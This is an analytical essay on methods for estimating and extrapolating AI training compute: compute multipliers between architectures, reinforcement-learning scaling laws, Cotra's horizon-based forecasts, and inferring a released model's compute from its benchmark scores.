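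*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay and colleagues, 2022) compared how different architectures scale. Wesanekar and colleagues cite it as showing that the best architecture can change with scale. But Gundlach and colleagues point to several earlier studies that found little difference in scaling exponents between architectures or training methods.

In their own test, Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks common in language modelling before 2017. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. As training compute C increased, the loss above the floor fell as C^−0.093 for transformers and as C^−0.067 for LSTMs. With those exponents, the transformer's multiplier almost doubles every time the LSTM's compute increases tenfold.

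The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times less to reach a loss 2.5 above it. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a multiplier of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compares 103 published transformers with 127 other models, estimates the transformer's contribution at about sevenfold. If the slopes differ, a single multiplier can be correct at only one scale.

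For most of the later changes they tested, the compute multiplier varied less with scale. A transformer with modern components had an exponent of 0.093, and one with older components had 0.089. Over a millionfold increase in compute, that gap would change the multiplier by less than a factor of two. But multiplying the gains from separate changes doesn't reliably give their combined gain. The product of the individual gains, including the switch from LSTMs, was 21.7, while a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

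This study's weakness is its long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs at the compute level of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the curves keep their measured positions at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total falls to 485 when the gap between the two exponents is 25 percent smaller than measured, and rises to 35,860 when it is 25 percent larger. Epoch AI also objects to extrapolating from such small experiments across about five orders of magnitude.

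Each fitted exponent has a margin of error of 0.001 or less, but that margin doesn't account for poor tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for the larger LSTMs could narrow the gap, much as better settings for small models changed Kaplan's exponent. There is decent evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but the size of that advantage at 10²² FLOP is little more than a guess.

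Mixture-of-experts models are a more current example. Gundlach and colleagues assume, based on earlier literature, that these models need half as much compute as ordinary transformers at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain is larger and grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other a gain of 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOP. If an ordinary transformer needs 10²² FLOP to reach some loss, a mixture-of-experts model would need 5 × 10²¹ FLOP with a gain of 2, or 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP with a gain of 7.

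The choice of reference also changes how fast methods seem to improve. If mixture-of-experts models always have a twofold efficiency gain over ordinary transformers, a series of ever larger ones shows no progress against that reference. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same models appear to become about 63 percent more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs. In both comparisons the method stays the same and only the compute grows. A figure for effective compute therefore means little without a named reference method.

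Tests at a single model size can't show whether a change's benefit grows with scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The evidence is a literature review and tests on a language model with about 165 million parameters, where three smaller improvements together gave a multiplier of about 3.5. A comment on the article's LessWrong version objects that the three largest advances all began at tiny scale, and that the experiments don't show whether the gains depend on compute. The second objection seems right, because the tests used only one model size. FlashAttention, one of the three improvements tested, saves time without reducing the number of operations, so it shouldn't raise a multiplier that counts FLOP.

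### Measuring again at the current scale

A changing multiplier is less of a problem if developers measure it often. Davidson (2026) makes this point in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, as part of a debate about whether AI systems that improve AI software could cause very rapid progress without more hardware. Forecasts of such progress rely on past efficiency gains, and they will be too optimistic if growing compute inflated those gains.

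Davidson illustrates the size of the problem with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods have a multiplier of about 3.3. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the multiplier is 2.5.

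The bias is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, which would make the bias even smaller. In the invented curves for architectures A and B, assuming that B's multiplier stays constant over a threefold increase in A's compute causes an error of about 25 percent, compared with a factor of 100 over ten orders of magnitude.

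This is a good answer for a company that keeps training models with both its old and new methods, but the company still has to extrapolate. In Davidson's example, its largest run with the 2025 methods used 10²⁵ FLOP, so it has to extend the old curve tenfold to estimate what 10²⁶ FLOP would have achieved. The company also can't multiply together the results from many years to find how much compute a much older method would need today, because each multiplier applies at a different scale.

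Outsiders rarely have a developer's loss curves, and they can't retrain its latest model with last year's compute. Davidson asks companies to publish these measurements. Until they do, outsiders usually have to take the multiplier for a large new model from much smaller experiments or from a different developer's models.

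## Experiment: when the task itself is different

Loss curves and compute multipliers compare models on the same task. When the task changes, the compute needed per example often stays about the same, because developers can reuse the network. A transformer with a billion parameters uses about six billion FLOP to train on one token, whether the token represents part of a word, a patch of an image or a move in a game. But one task may need thousands of times as many tokens as another, and developers can't predict that difference by counting operations.

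### The same curves with different constants

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, projected the compute needed to reach target accuracies well beyond the best results of the time. They profiled networks for five tasks to count operations. To work out how much data each target would need, they used learning curves from earlier experiments, in which the error fell as a power of the number of training examples m:

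error = α ÷ m^β

A similar formula gave the model size. The last column here converts their projected training times on a single chip back into FLOP:

| Task | Training FLOP per parameter per example | β | Growth in data | Compute for one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 1,111 | 0.309 | 81× | 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Recognizing speech | 775 | 0.291 | 33× | 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
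| Translating | 149 | 0.128 | 750× | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| Predicting words | 481 | 0.066 | 100× | 3.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| Predicting characters | 900 | 0.092 | 971× | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The FLOP per parameter per example differ by a factor of 7.5 at most, while the compute differs by a factor of about 40,000. The factor of 7.5 is partly due to how examples are counted, because one example can be a whole sequence. The character network uses 900 FLOP per parameter per example, but it runs for 150 steps on each example, so it uses the usual six FLOP per parameter per step.

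Most of the error from borrowing another task's scaling curve comes from the exponent β. The target for word prediction was to lower the loss from 3.37 to 2.48. Hestness and colleagues projected that this would take 100 times as much data and a model 23 times as large. With the exponent for images, it would take only 2.7 times as much data, and the image formulas give a model only 1.8 times as large. Using the image curves would therefore underestimate the growth in compute by a factor of almost 500, even with a perfect operation count.

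These projections assume that the architecture stays the same. Developers of language models soon replaced recurrent networks with transformers, which need much less compute for the same loss, so the language projections are a poor guide to how much compute later models needed.

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) kept the architecture mostly the same across tasks. They trained transformers on images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems, and compared the results with existing ones for language. In every domain they trained on, the loss followed a power law plus a constant. The best model size grew as compute raised to a power between 0.64 and 0.75, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had found for language.

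The loss exponent did not transfer, even between two resolutions of the same images. It was 0.19 at 8 × 8 pixels and 0.10 at 32 × 32. Halving the loss above its floor therefore takes 38 times as much compute at 8 × 8 and about 1,000 times as much at 32 × 32.

The coefficients differed too. According to the fitted formulas, a billion parameters is the best model size for a budget of 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in language, 1.0 × 10²¹ for 32 × 32 images and 2.2 × 10²¹ for mathematics. An estimate based only on the model's size and the language formula would be too low by a factor of 16 for images and 36 for mathematics.

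The agreement on model size is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Chinchilla study later corrected the exponent for language to 0.5. Henighan and colleagues used similar methods in every domain, so their exponents could agree because they share a bias.

### Predicting a large board from small ones

Transfer between tasks works best when a single number describes how the tasks differ. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, tested this with Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself. Jones measured strength with Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win, and set the rating of perfect play to zero.

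Between random and perfect play, the best rating for a given amount of training compute followed

rating = 510 × log₁₀(FLOP) − 430 × board width − 4,400

Setting the rating to zero gives the compute needed for perfect play, about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP on a 9 × 9 board. Adding one row and one column multiplies this compute by seven. The slope stayed at about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute across board sizes, while the starting point shifted by a predictable amount.

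Jones also fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone and used it to predict results on the larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and the error shrank exponentially as more small boards went into the fit. An 11 × 11 board should take about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, 49 times as much compute as a 9 × 9 board. Jones didn't test this prediction, because the program used as the standard of perfect play could only handle boards up to 9 × 9.

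*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that later experiments found similar scaling in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. But no variable like board width connects Hex to Pentago, so someone with a complete set of Hex curves would still have to train small agents on Pentago to find out where its curve starts.

The comparison also requires both agents to use the same amount of search during play. In Hex, ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much search at test time. If the reference agent searches more than the target agent, its training compute will underestimate the training compute the target needs.

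### Reinforcement learning and the horizon

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for its own attempts. There is usually no loss to plot, and a game score can rise unevenly as the agent's skill improves. In the shooting game StarPilot, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but little more to score 15 or 20.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, got around this by measuring performance in units of compute. An agent's intrinsic performance, I, is the least compute that any model in the same family needs to reach its score. They found that it depends on the number of parameters N and the number of interactions with the game E:

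1 ÷ I^β = (N₀ ÷ N)^a + (E₀ ÷ E)^b

Here β, N₀, E₀, a and b are fitted constants. After an early phase of training, the formula held for three simple video games, one-against-one matches of the strategy game Dota 2, and recognizing handwritten digits. The best model size again grew as a power of compute, with exponents from about 0.4 to 0.8. Hilton and colleagues consider these values too uncertain to rule out that the exponent is 0.5 in every domain.

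That range is far too wide for a long extrapolation. If a model becomes a thousand times larger, an exponent of 0.8 implies about 5,600 times as much compute, and an exponent of 0.4 implies 32 million times as much.

The coefficients varied more than measurement problems could explain. Dota 2 and digit recognition had similar exponents, but a model of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2. Henighan and colleagues found a gap of only about twentyfold between language and small images.

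A likely cause is the horizon length, which is how much experience a learner must process to get one useful piece of feedback. Hilton and colleagues varied it artificially in the digit task. The agent got its reward immediately after each answer, but they made the learning algorithm also give credit to earlier, unrelated answers, over a horizon h of 1 to 256 steps. This adds noise, and the agent needs more examples to average it out. In theory,

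interactions needed = a + b × h

where a is the cost of the task with immediate feedback and b the extra cost per step. (These constants have nothing to do with the exponents above.) The experiments fitted this well, except for larger models and very short horizons. With invented values of a = 1 million and b = 10,000, going from a horizon of 1 to 256 raises the number of interactions only 3.5-fold. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises it almost tenfold, because the first term no longer matters.

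The experiment leaves out two of the hardest parts of real tasks, because each digit is independent of the previous ones and the agent never has to search for a sequence of actions that earns any reward. A task that needs such exploration could take far more interactions than the formula predicts.

Because intrinsic performance is defined by compute, it can't be used to forecast a score that no agent has reached. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used Elo ratings to make such forecasts. They had different agents play the same levels of StarPilot and Craftax, a survival game with dungeons, and counted the higher score on each level as a win. They fitted curves to agents trained with 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and extrapolated to compute 10 and 100 times beyond that range.

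At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the predicted ratings were off by 41 points in StarPilot and 45 in Craftax. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, they were about 80 points too high in both games. An 80-point error changes the win rate by only about 11 percentage points. But the ratings rose by just 241 and 224 points per tenfold increase in compute, so inferring compute from the final ratings with these curves would give less than half the true figure. That is still a good result for a hundredfold extrapolation, and much better than extrapolating the raw scores.

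The exponents for the best model size were nearly identical in the two games (0.44 and 0.43), but the coefficients differed. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the best StarPilot agent learned from about 2.7 billion frames. The best Craftax agent learned from about 38 billion, and its network used about a fourteenth as many operations per frame.

The trend also reversed temporarily in Craftax. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and won again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suspect that agents in this range stopped fighting enemies as they learned to enter the dungeon, replacing one skill with another and so gaining little from a bigger network. Small experiments in that range would have shown the wrong trend. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law covers every reinforcement-learning task.

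### Counting compute for reasoning models

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. Writing takes only forward passes, at two FLOP per active parameter per token. Learning from an attempt takes a forward and a backward pass, at six. Leaving out attention and the cost of scoring, that gives

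reinforcement-learning compute ≈ active parameters × (2 × tokens written + 6 × tokens used in updates)

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 32 attempts at each of 200,000 problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. Generating these 64 billion tokens and training on all of them takes 5.1 × 10²² FLOP. If the developer discards three-quarters of the attempts before the update, the total is 2.2 × 10²² FLOP.

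The pretraining rule leaves out almost all of this because it multiplies the parameters by the number of tokens in the dataset. If each problem is 200 tokens long, the dataset has 40 million tokens, and the rule gives 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times too low if the model learns from every attempt.

Some algorithms use more compute per example. In their video-game experiments, Hilton and colleagues used one that takes nine forward and seven backward passes per interaction, or 46 FLOP per connection instead of six. Jones's Hex agents searched a tree of 64 positions before each move, so choosing a move probably took far more compute than learning from it once.

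Chip time is also harder to convert to compute. In reinforcement learning, the model writes each attempt one token at a time, which often leaves the chip idle while it loads data from memory. Applying a pretraining run's utilization to the chip-hours would therefore probably overestimate the compute.

### Borrowing from another developer's run

Outsiders rarely know how many attempts a model made, so they start from what is known about another model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes how quickly such a reference can go out of date. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Then developers found ways to use much more reinforcement learning productively. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for this stage could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate,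 if pretraining compute stayed the same, this stage would grow from 1 percent of it to 10 percent after four months and 100 percent after eight.

Epoch AI allows for this uncertainty in its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its median estimate of total training compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it estimates that reinforcement learning used 10 to 200 percent as much compute as pretraining. The total is therefore between 1.1 and 3 times the pretraining compute, so it would be uncertain by a factor of 2.7 even if the pretraining compute were known exactly.

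Extrapolating from OpenAI's earlier models would have given a much worse estimate for GPT-5. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list of large models, puts GPT-4 at 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A hundred times that is 20 to 80 times the estimate for GPT-5. OpenAI instead put more reinforcement learning into a smaller model. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance.

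Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 depends on its estimate for the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It puts Sonnet at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP based on benchmark scores, and notes a comment by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that training the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Because Opus 4 is larger, Epoch AI reasons that it took more compute, probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the Sonnet estimate is wrong, the Opus estimate is likely to be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI labels the Opus estimate "Speculative".

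### Extrapolating reinforcement learning in language models

A developer with its own small runs can fit a curve instead. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the share of problems a model solves, R, as an S-shaped function of reinforcement-learning compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. They measured the score on 1,000 problems held out from training and found this curve more stable than a power law.

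Inverting the curve is risky near the ceiling, A. With invented values of R₀ = 20 percent, A = 60 percent, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 chip-hours, reaching 58 percent takes 190,000 chip-hours. If the ceiling is really 62 percent, it takes 95,000. In either case, no amount of compute gets the model to 65 percent.

The curve also depends on the model that goes into reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a large mixture-of-experts model matched an 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. This comparison excludes pretraining compute, which would normally be higher for the larger model.

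*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests how far such curves extend. Scores usually flatten near the ceiling only late in training, later than most runs reach, so the paper also fits a simpler law in which the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both the curve and the simpler law fitted the observed data very closely. In mathematics, they also predicted performance well at up to twice the fitted compute, but their predictions for coding and planning varied more. Even twice the compute is a much smaller extrapolation than the hundredfold one in Zheng and colleagues' games. A close fit to the early part of a run is therefore weak evidence about a much longer run, particularly outside mathematics.

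### Cotra's horizon multiplier

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines extrapolates across tasks on a much larger scale. It estimates the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had a learning curve for that, so Cotra based the model's size on the human brain and the amount of data on scaling laws for language models. She then multiplied by the horizon length to allow for tasks where feedback is rare.

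AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an article about forecasting, quotes Cotra's definition. The effective horizon length is how much data a model must process, on average, to tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. It is measured in subjective seconds, or seconds of experience. Delayed consequences lengthen it, and so do noisy rewards and rare but important situations. The calculation is

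training compute = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length in seconds × number of pieces of feedback

The number of pieces of feedback grows as the parameter count to the power of 0.8, an exponent based largely on Kaplan and colleagues' work. A reader's comment on Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives the report's median as 22 trillion.

For the FLOP per second, *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), a shorter calculation that builds on Cotra's, uses a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for the brain. Suppose a model takes 10¹⁵ FLOP to learn from each second of experience. With 22 trillion pieces of feedback, the result is:

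| Horizon length | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 1 hour | 7.9 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 1 year | 6.9 × 10³⁵ FLOP |

Cotra's median estimates, assuming 2020 training methods, were about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons, 3 × 10³⁴ for medium ones and 10³⁸ for long ones. The model is about the same size in all three cases, so nearly all of the ten-millionfold range comes from the assumption about feedback.

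### Do the premises hold?

The data exponent was too low, but this error matters least. After the Chinchilla study, Cotra acknowledged that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters. For a model a thousand times larger than the reference, the correction raises the data requirement about fourfold.

A commenter on Cotra's update objects to using the brain's size as a reference. An animal can't easily double its data, since it would have to live twice as long or take in information twice as fast. Brains may therefore have evolved to be too large for the data they get, and a smaller artificial network with more data could match them. Another commenter replies that a smaller network trained for longer would use about as much compute in total. This reply is only partly convincing, because if brains are far from the best balance between size and data, a better-balanced network should also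 need less compute.

Hilton and colleagues' digit experiment only partly supports the horizon multiplier. The amount of data needed rose linearly with the horizon, but from a fixed starting amount. Multiplying the whole estimate by the horizon is therefore too pessimistic until that fixed amount becomes negligible, and they say it is unclear whether this happens in any realistic task.

The weakest premise is that a model must practise at the full length of the task. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* suggests that a model might learn steps of about one second and chain them into longer reasoning. But AI Futures Project argues that people learn to handle long projects partly by living through them, and that a company can't have an AI practise founding a business a billion times a day.

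Models trained since then have made the pessimistic version hard to defend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task must take people before a model fails at it half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* puts this at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 by early 2026, but cautions that METR had few tasks that long. For a 12-hour horizon and the same brain-sized model as before, the formula gives 9.5 × 10³² FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training the earlier Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if Opus 4.6 took ten times as much, the formula's answer would be about 600,000 times too high for this kind of work.

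This doesn't refute the formula outright, because METR's horizon is different from Cotra's effective horizon. A program that takes a person 12 hours to write can be tested in seconds, so the effective horizon may be short even though the task is long. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers some support for this, estimating that models can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as those in METR's tests when the results are easy to check. The quality of the feedback seems to matter at least as much as the length of the task. This is consistent with Cotra's idea but makes it hard to use, since nobody knows how to work out the effective horizon from a description of a job. Software is also a favourable case, and work with slow, ambiguous results may still need much more training.

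In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) instead attributes the report's main error to its forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra based that forecast mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, then assumed somewhat slower gains. By Alexander's figures, she expected training efficiency to grow about 30 percent a year, but it actually tripled each year. Over five years, the difference makes the compute requirement about 65 times too high.

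Alexander argues that the choice of horizon matters little by comparison. That is reasonable for forecasting dates, but not for estimating compute. By Alexander's account, effective compute has recently grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, so a ten-millionfold difference between short and long horizons amounts to only about seven years of growth, or nearly 13 years at the 3.6-fold annual growth Cotra expected. But an estimate of the compute for a particular training run still differs by the full factor of ten million depending on the horizon.

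Defenders also disagree about what the method is for. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard and uses the estimates as limits. The evidence so far fits this reading better, because models have learned long software tasks with far less compute than Cotra's medians. But a limit of 10³⁸ FLOP rules out very little. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* describes a similar problem in their own report, where different reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousand times apart. The commenter explained that spread in the introduction and focused the rest of the report on possible scenarios and how to respond to them.

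## Observation: inferring compute from a released model's performance

Some developers disclose neither a model's architecture nor the chips used to train it, but anyone can test the model once it is released. An estimator can compare its scores with those of models that have known training compute on the same tests, and infer how much compute a model with such scores usually takes to train. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

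### From scores to compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. Models trained with very little compute do no better than guessing, and the best models get nearly everything right. In between, the score climbs with the logarithm of training compute, so the whole curve looks like a stretched S:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (log₁₀ C − m)))

Here C is training compute, b sets how steep the curve is, and m is the value of log₁₀ C at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling.

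Epoch AI starts with models whose compute and scores are both known, such as Llama 3, Mistral Large and Nemotron 4, and fits one curve per benchmark. It then solves each curve for the compute that matches the target's score:

log₁₀ C = m + (1 ÷ b) × ln((score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − score))

Each benchmark gives its own estimate of compute. The errors in these estimates are multiplicative, so it makes sense to average the logarithms. Estimates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP then combine to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI also repeats the fit with some scores held out, to check that the results stay reasonable, and considers what it knows about the developer's computing resources.

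Holding out scores can expose an estimate that depends too much on one odd result, but it can't reveal that the target's developer trained more efficiently than everyone else, because that would push the estimates from all the benchmarks in the same direction. The estimates could agree closely and all be five times too high. A harder test is to hold out a whole reference model, preferably the newest, and estimate its compute from the others.

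### When a score is close to the ceiling

Suppose a benchmark has four answers per question, so guessing scores 25 percent. MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, is like this. About 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so an honest model can't score much above 93 percent. With that floor and ceiling, and invented values of m = 24 and b = 2, a score of 70 percent gives

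log₁₀ C = 24 + ½ × ln(45 ÷ 23) = 24.34

or 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The invented curve isn't far from reality. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, which the curve converts to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within the range of 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI gives for that model.

The table shows the effect of a one-point error in the measured score. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone typically shifts a score of 90 percent by about one point.

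| Measured score | Estimated compute | If the true score is one point lower | If it is one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 90% | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 92% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No upper limit |

A one-point error in a score of 70 percent changes the compute estimate by less than a tenth, but a score of 92 percent is compatible with any amount of compute above about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

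The ceiling is itself an estimate, and an error in it greatly changes the compute inferred from scores near the top. If the ceiling is really 95 percent, a score of 92 percent means 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 1.3 × 10²⁶, while the estimate for a score of 70 percent falls by only about 9 percent. Estimates are similarly sensitive for scores near the guessing level, so a benchmark is useful only for targets that score on the steep part of its curve. That rules out most older benchmarks for the strongest models. The newest benchmarks are hard to use because few models with known compute have scored well on them.

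### Equal efficiency

Reading compute off a curve assumes that the target's developer needed as much compute as the reference models' developers to reach a given score. If the target's methods need only a third of the compute, the estimate is three times too high. (The target's compute multiplier, measured against the references, is 3.)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly methods improve. It first puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, assigning each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. This step uses no information about compute.

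They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family share the same training methods and data, so differences in capability come mainly from compute. Within each family, capability rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The constant b measures the quality of the methods (it is unrelated to the steepness above). Across the three families, k averaged 0.168. For the most capable models at each date, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 each year, calculated as e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168).

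At that rate, the estimate is three times too high if the target is only seven months newer than its references, and six times too high if it is a year newer.

On the same scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 2.65 at its high reasoning setting. If both had used equally efficient methods, GPT-5 would have needed about 500 times as much compute (e^(1.05 ÷ 0.168)). That would be 5 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 100 to 400 times Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5.

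Correcting for 2.4 years of sixfold annual gains divides the ratio by about 74. The estimate of GPT-5's compute is then 7 × 10²⁵ to 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, between 1.4 and 6 times Epoch AI's figure. The correction brings the estimate much closer to that figure, but this doesn't independently confirm the sixfold rate, because Ho and colleagues derived that rate from the same capability scores.

The correction is also uncertain. The estimated annual gain is 4-fold, 5-fold or 20-fold, depending on which Llama family is used to estimate k, and the uncertainty ranges from no gain to 50-fold. The Llama 3.1 family causes most of the spread because its k is 0.12, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 for the two older families. Ho and colleagues distrust that result but found no good reason to exclude it. The choice of k matters even when two models use equally good methods. A capability gap of 0.3 means about 4.5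 times as much compute with the Llama 2 value of k and about 12 times as much with the Llama 3.1 value.

One remedy is to compare the target only with similar models. Epoch AI did this for leading language models of 2024, using only reference models whose methods were at least roughly as efficient as Llama 3's. This is sensible, but the estimator has to judge the target's efficiency first, which is hard because a developer that hides its architecture and hardware usually hides its methods too.

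Release dates are an imperfect substitute. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies Ho and colleagues' method with a different scale, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this change was specific to OpenAI. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. If both changes came from better training methods, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model released in the same month of early 2025 could have had very different efficiencies.

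### Does the curve stay put?

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion for some benchmarks in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks and fitted an S-shaped curve to the upper edge of the results. For each amount of pretraining compute, the curve gives a score that only 2 percent of models should exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score is 42 percent on GPQA (difficult science questions), 56 percent on MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) and 54 percent on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH.

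Inverting such a curve gives roughly the minimum training compute. A GPQA score of 42 percent implies about 10²⁴ FLOP if the target's developer was among the most successful at that budget. A less successful developer would have needed more compute for the same score. The method in Epoch AI's documentation instead fits all the reference models, so the two estimates should differ.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the edge moves over time by fitting a curve to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. In mathematics, too many newer models scored above the curve fitted to the earliest period.

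The test is easier to pass than it sounds, because most of the periods lasted only three months. Even a sixfold annual gain is a factor of just 1.6 over three months, which would be hard to see. In a stronger second test, they evaluated about 2,400 more open-weight models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old curves still marked the upper limit of performance on most benchmarks, with the main exceptions again in mathematics.

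This is hard to reconcile with a sixfold gain that applies equally to every skill. Methods have probably improved much faster for some skills than for others. In a separate analysis by model size, the best expected score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3 to 94 percent in mathematics and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the data. Some of that rise may reflect more compute, since developers have been training small models on more data.

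Knowledge benchmarks are therefore a better basis for estimating pretraining compute. Models straight out of pretraining already score close to the upper edge on MMLU-Pro, so later training can't raise their scores much, but they score far below it on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found that the edge in mathematics moved mostly among models trained with a lot of compute, so an old mathematics curve would give wrong estimates mainly for large models, whose compute people most want to know.

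### Scores from sources other than pretraining

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can end up much more capable than its own compute would suggest. Suppose a teacher took 10²⁵ FLOP and its student another 10²⁴, and the student scores as well as an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10²⁴. Inverting the curve gives 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the student's own compute but less than half of the combined total. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their analysis of efficiency for this reason, but an outsider often can't tell whether a closed model is distilled.

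Reinforcement learning also raises scores, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 rely on it heavily. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o3 scores 0.74 higher than the earlier GPT-4o. If their training methods were equally efficient, that gap would imply that o3 used about 80 times as much training compute. But the two models have nearly the same pretraining loss, so o3's pretraining probably didn't use much more compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, a later model, used at most twice as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If that limit also holds for o3, and its pretraining took as much compute as GPT-4o's, then o3 used at most 3 times GPT-4o's training compute, and the estimate based on scores is more than 25 times too high.

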